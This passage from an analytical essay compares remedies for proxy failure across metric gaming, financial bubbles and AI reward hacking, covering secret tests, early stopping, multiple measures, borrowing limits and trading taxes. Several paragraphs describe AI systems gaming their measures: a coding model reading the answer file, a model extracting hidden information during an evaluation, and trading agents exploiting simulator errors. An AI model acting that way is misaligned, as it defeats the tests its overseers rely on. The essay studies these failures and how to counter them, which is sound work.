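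Discounting corrects for luck but does not prevent gaming. An official in Hanoi who knew that half the tails came from farms could halve his estimate of the rats killed, but residents would still profit from breeding rats. Discounting also helps little in a bubble. A house buyer who discounts an optimistic valuation can avoid overpaying, but a trader who pays 119 for a share worth 100, to resell it for 120, hasn't overestimated its worth.

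The right discount also depends on how the errors are distributed. Halving suits the interview example, but if the firm's faulty software gives someone a score of 500, halving it leaves 250, still far above any genuine score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results on heavy tails give a reason not to assume that errors follow a normal curve.

### Stopping early and staying close to known behaviour

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose and then fell, so a developer who stopped near the peak would have kept most of the benefit. Penalizing a model for moving far from its original version has a similar aim, though it can fail when errors have heavy tails. Both methods rely on the proxy being more trustworthy near behaviour that people have already checked.

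Health officials in England could have used the same idea by easing the pressure on hospitals when the patient survey results began to differ from the official waiting times. The survey would be useful for this only while hospitals gained nothing by improving its results. A developer likewise needs a second measure that training doesn't reward.

This remedy is harmful if noise is the only problem, because a firm that interviews fewer applicants then simply makes a worse hire.

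When traders use their own money, it is unclear what a regulator would stop. One option is to end the asset's life on a known date, because a rational bubble can't form if everyone knows when trading will end. But a known end date would work through traders' reasoning about the last buyer, and stopping a training run early involves no such reasoning. A known end date also failed to prevent bubbles in Smith, Suchanek and Williams's laboratory markets, where traders knew when their shares would stop paying dividends.

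### Secret, random and multiple measures

People can't aim at a measure they don't know about, so Manheim recommends keeping the measure secret where agents understand the goal well enough to work towards it without knowing the measure. Exam questions are the obvious example. He warns that secrecy becomes less effective over time, because people can infer from the rewards what the regulator is checking.

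In AI training, secrecy fails for a similar reason, but the system doesn't have to infer anything. If hidden tests decide which strategies survive, strategies that exploit those tests become more common even if the model knows nothing about the tests. Hiding a test from a model that can plan may still help, although GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden information during METR's evaluation. It is safer to keep some tests out of training. In both cases, a secret measure is most reliable while its results don't feed back to the agents. Traders need this kind of feedback because they have to know the price to trade.

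Randomising the measure can make up for limited testing. Suppose a coin toss after the school year decides whether the teacher's bonus depends on basic skills or creative thinking. An hour spent on either is then equally likely to count, so she has reason to divide her ten hours evenly. This requires a usable test of creative thinking, and if one existed, the school could simply reward both. Random weights reduce the testing needed, but Manheim notes that they usually fit the goal less well than carefully chosen ones, and that people may find them unfair.

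A third option is to use several measures at once. This can stop a school from cutting art classes to make room for arithmetic, and Choi and colleagues found that it made managers less likely to mistake a measure for the goal. But each added measure can also be gamed, and one trick may work on all of them. A teacher who alters answer sheets can do so in five subjects as easily as in one, and a coding model that can read the answer file may pass every test that uses it.

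A market price already combines many opinions. If 100 traders value a share with independent errors of about 20, their average is typically off by only about 2. But if a shared belief also makes each of them value it 15 too high, the average will still be about 15 too high. Adding more traders therefore reduces independent errors but doesn't correct the shared expectation that a bubble usually involves.

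### Measures that are hard to separate from the goal

The most direct remedy is to choose a measure that agents can raise only by serving the goal. Manheim recommends first working out how the measured activity is supposed to lead to the goal. For example, students who attend class may learn more, but rewarding attendance can fill the room with students who sleep or disrupt the lesson.

Closing off ways to score well without meeting the goal is a remedy that carries over well from institutions to AI systems. Nutrition researchers can test for nutrients in people's bodies instead of asking them what they ate. A developer can run a program on new inputs, so that a stored list of answers no longer passes. But the remedy can also close off too much. Manheim points out that paying teachers for hours in the classroom discourages them from preparing lessons, and that requiring each useful activity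 separately would take away their discretion to choose the best ones.

Lending can use the same remedy if the lender bears some of the losses. In the earlier mortgage example, checks costing $200 prevented $1,000 of losses. If the lender has to keep a share of every loan, that share must be above a fifth for the checks to pay for themselves, and slightly higher to cover the profit on ten lost sales as well. In Baker's model, this rule puts a missing outcome back into the measure that guides the lender.

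For traders using their own money, profit already includes the losses. A promise to buy the asset back for a fixed sum could instead tie its price to its worth. Henning and colleagues' shares carried such a promise, but prices in the markets with human traders were still far from the promised sum. A promise that takes effect only at the end may do little to restrain trading before then.

### Short selling, borrowing limits and trading taxes

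The laboratory markets mentioned earlier that had no bubbles or crashes allowed short selling and banned buying with borrowed money. This supports using the two rules together, but doesn't show how much each contributed.

Short selling would do much less against a rational bubble. In the example where a share worth 100 costs 110, a short seller borrows a share, sells it and earns 5% interest on the proceeds, ending the year with 115.5. Returning the share and its dividend then costs 116.7 if the bubble survives, which has a 90% chance, and 105 if it bursts. The 90% chance of losing about 1.2 cancels the 10% chance of gaining 10.5, so the average profit is zero, and traders have no reason to bet against the share even if they all know it is overpriced.

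A borrowing limit works on the borrower who can walk away. Return to the building that will be worth 168 or 42 with equal chances, at an interest rate of 5%. If buyers must put down a share d of the price from their own money, the most they would pay is

highest price = 160 / (1 + d)

With no deposit, the limit is 160. A 20% deposit lowers it to about 133, and a 60% deposit lowers it to 100, the building's fundamental value. At 60%, the buyer can repay the debt even in the bad outcome and has no losses left to pass on, so the formula doesn't hold for larger deposits. Requiring a deposit is the same remedy as making lenders keep part of their loans, and it can't remove a bubble among people who weren't borrowing.

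A tax on each sale makes resale less attractive. A buyer who expects to collect a dividend of 5 and resell a share for 120 next year can pay up to 119 today. With a 2% tax, the buyer would keep 117.6 of the sale price and could pay about 117. Lowering that price to 100 would take a tax of almost 17% if the expected resale price stayed at 120. But later buyers would face the tax too, which might lower the expected resale price, so a small tax could have a larger effect than this suggests.

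The tax would also fall on people whose trading corrects prices. In the earlier example of costly research, 20,000 in profits supported 20 informed traders who each spent 1,000. If the tax took 5,000 of those profits, only 15 would find the research worthwhile, and the price would become less accurate. A tax could therefore reduce overpricing or make prices worse, and only data from real or experimental markets could show which effect is larger.

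Paying people to expose misleading scores might work outside markets much as short selling does within them. A city could pay residents to report rat farms, and a developer could pay outsiders to find ways to cheat its tests. But a resident would only need to prove that a farm exists, whereas a short seller can be right about an asset's worth and still lose money while the price keeps rising.

### Selection on whoever chose the measure

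John and colleagues expect competition to limit proxy failure, because a company that pays for useless phone calls may go bankrupt. Whether competition has this effect depends on whether it rewards the goal. If customers choose AI models by their ranking, a developer that doesn't tune its models for the ranking may lose business to one that does.

In a boom, selection can work against the people who judge value correctly. A fund manager who avoids overpriced shares will lag behind other managers for as long as prices rise, and clients who look only at recent returns will move their money. The other managers eventually lose money in a crash, but the cautious manager may have lost those clients long before then. Saxena and colleagues' forecasting market is an extreme case, because an agent that kept forecasting the true value during a large bubble would have earned nothing.

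### Which transfers have been tried

The table shows where each remedy could help. It separates traders who use other people's money from those who use their own, because several remedies help with only one of these groups.

| Remedy | Metric gaming | Reward hacking | Bubbles, others' money | Bubbles, own money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker incentives | Yes | Yes, but less learning | Only if losses are shared | No |
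| Discounting high scores | For luck | For luck | For luck | For luck |
| Stopping early | With a second measure | With a second measure | Unclear | In theory, by another route |
| Secret measures | For a time | If kept out of training | For a time | No |
| Several measures | If one trick can't beat all | If one trick can't beat all | If one trick can't beat all | Only for independent errors |
| Measures tied to the goal | Yes | Yes | Yes, by sharing losses | Little effect in one experiment |
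| Selection on the regulator | If it rewards the goal | If it rewards the goal | Can backfire | Can backfire |

Remedies for the same problem in different fields are often more alike than remedies for different problems in the same field. Discounting deals with noise in every setting, and stopping early deals with unfamiliar extremes in both schools and AI training. This pattern fits Manheim and Garrabrant's view that several mechanisms are at work, each of which can occur in more than one field.

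Most of these entries rest on reasoning from theoretical models or on evidence from a single field. Choi and colleagues tested several measures on managers, Gao and colleagues measured the effects of further optimisation on language models, and the short-selling experiment used human traders. Anthropic's researchers reduced a model's wider misbehaviour by telling it that cheating was acceptable, a remedy that clearly wouldn't have helped in Chicago's schools.

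*Law-Strength Frontiers and a No-Free-Lunch Result for Law-Seeking Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2025) comes closer to testing whether a remedy carries over. It applied a penalty of the kind used in AI training to a simulated options market. Real option prices should obey certain rules, or traders could make a profit without risk. Zhang built a simulator whose prices always obeyed the rules, then trained a neural network to imitate it. The network made small mistakes, and trading agents that learned inside it could earn fake profits by exploiting them. Zhang penalised the agents according to how far prices strayed from the rules.

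The penalty didn't make the agents better than very simple strategies. Every penalised version earned nothing or lost money on average, and coped worse with sudden shocks. A strategy that never traded earned about 0.019 per step, which is puzzling for a strategy with no position and a reason to treat the exact figures with caution. Zhang recommends building the rules into what agents can do, since agents can trade a penalty off against profit. But this was still reward hacking, in a market setting. The agents exploited errors in a simulator, and traders didn't push prices up in the expectation that others would pay more.

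A direct comparison between people and AI systems would be fairly easy to run. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* already reports on models trained under 72 sets of flawed rules. Researchers could have people play under the same rules for real money, then add the same remedy, such as a smaller reward or a second measure, to a random half of the cases for both groups. If a remedy closed the same loopholes for people and models, that would be much better evidence of a shared mechanism than both having found them. It would be best to start with the imaginary worlds, because neither the players nor the models could rely on remembering what people had done under the real rules.
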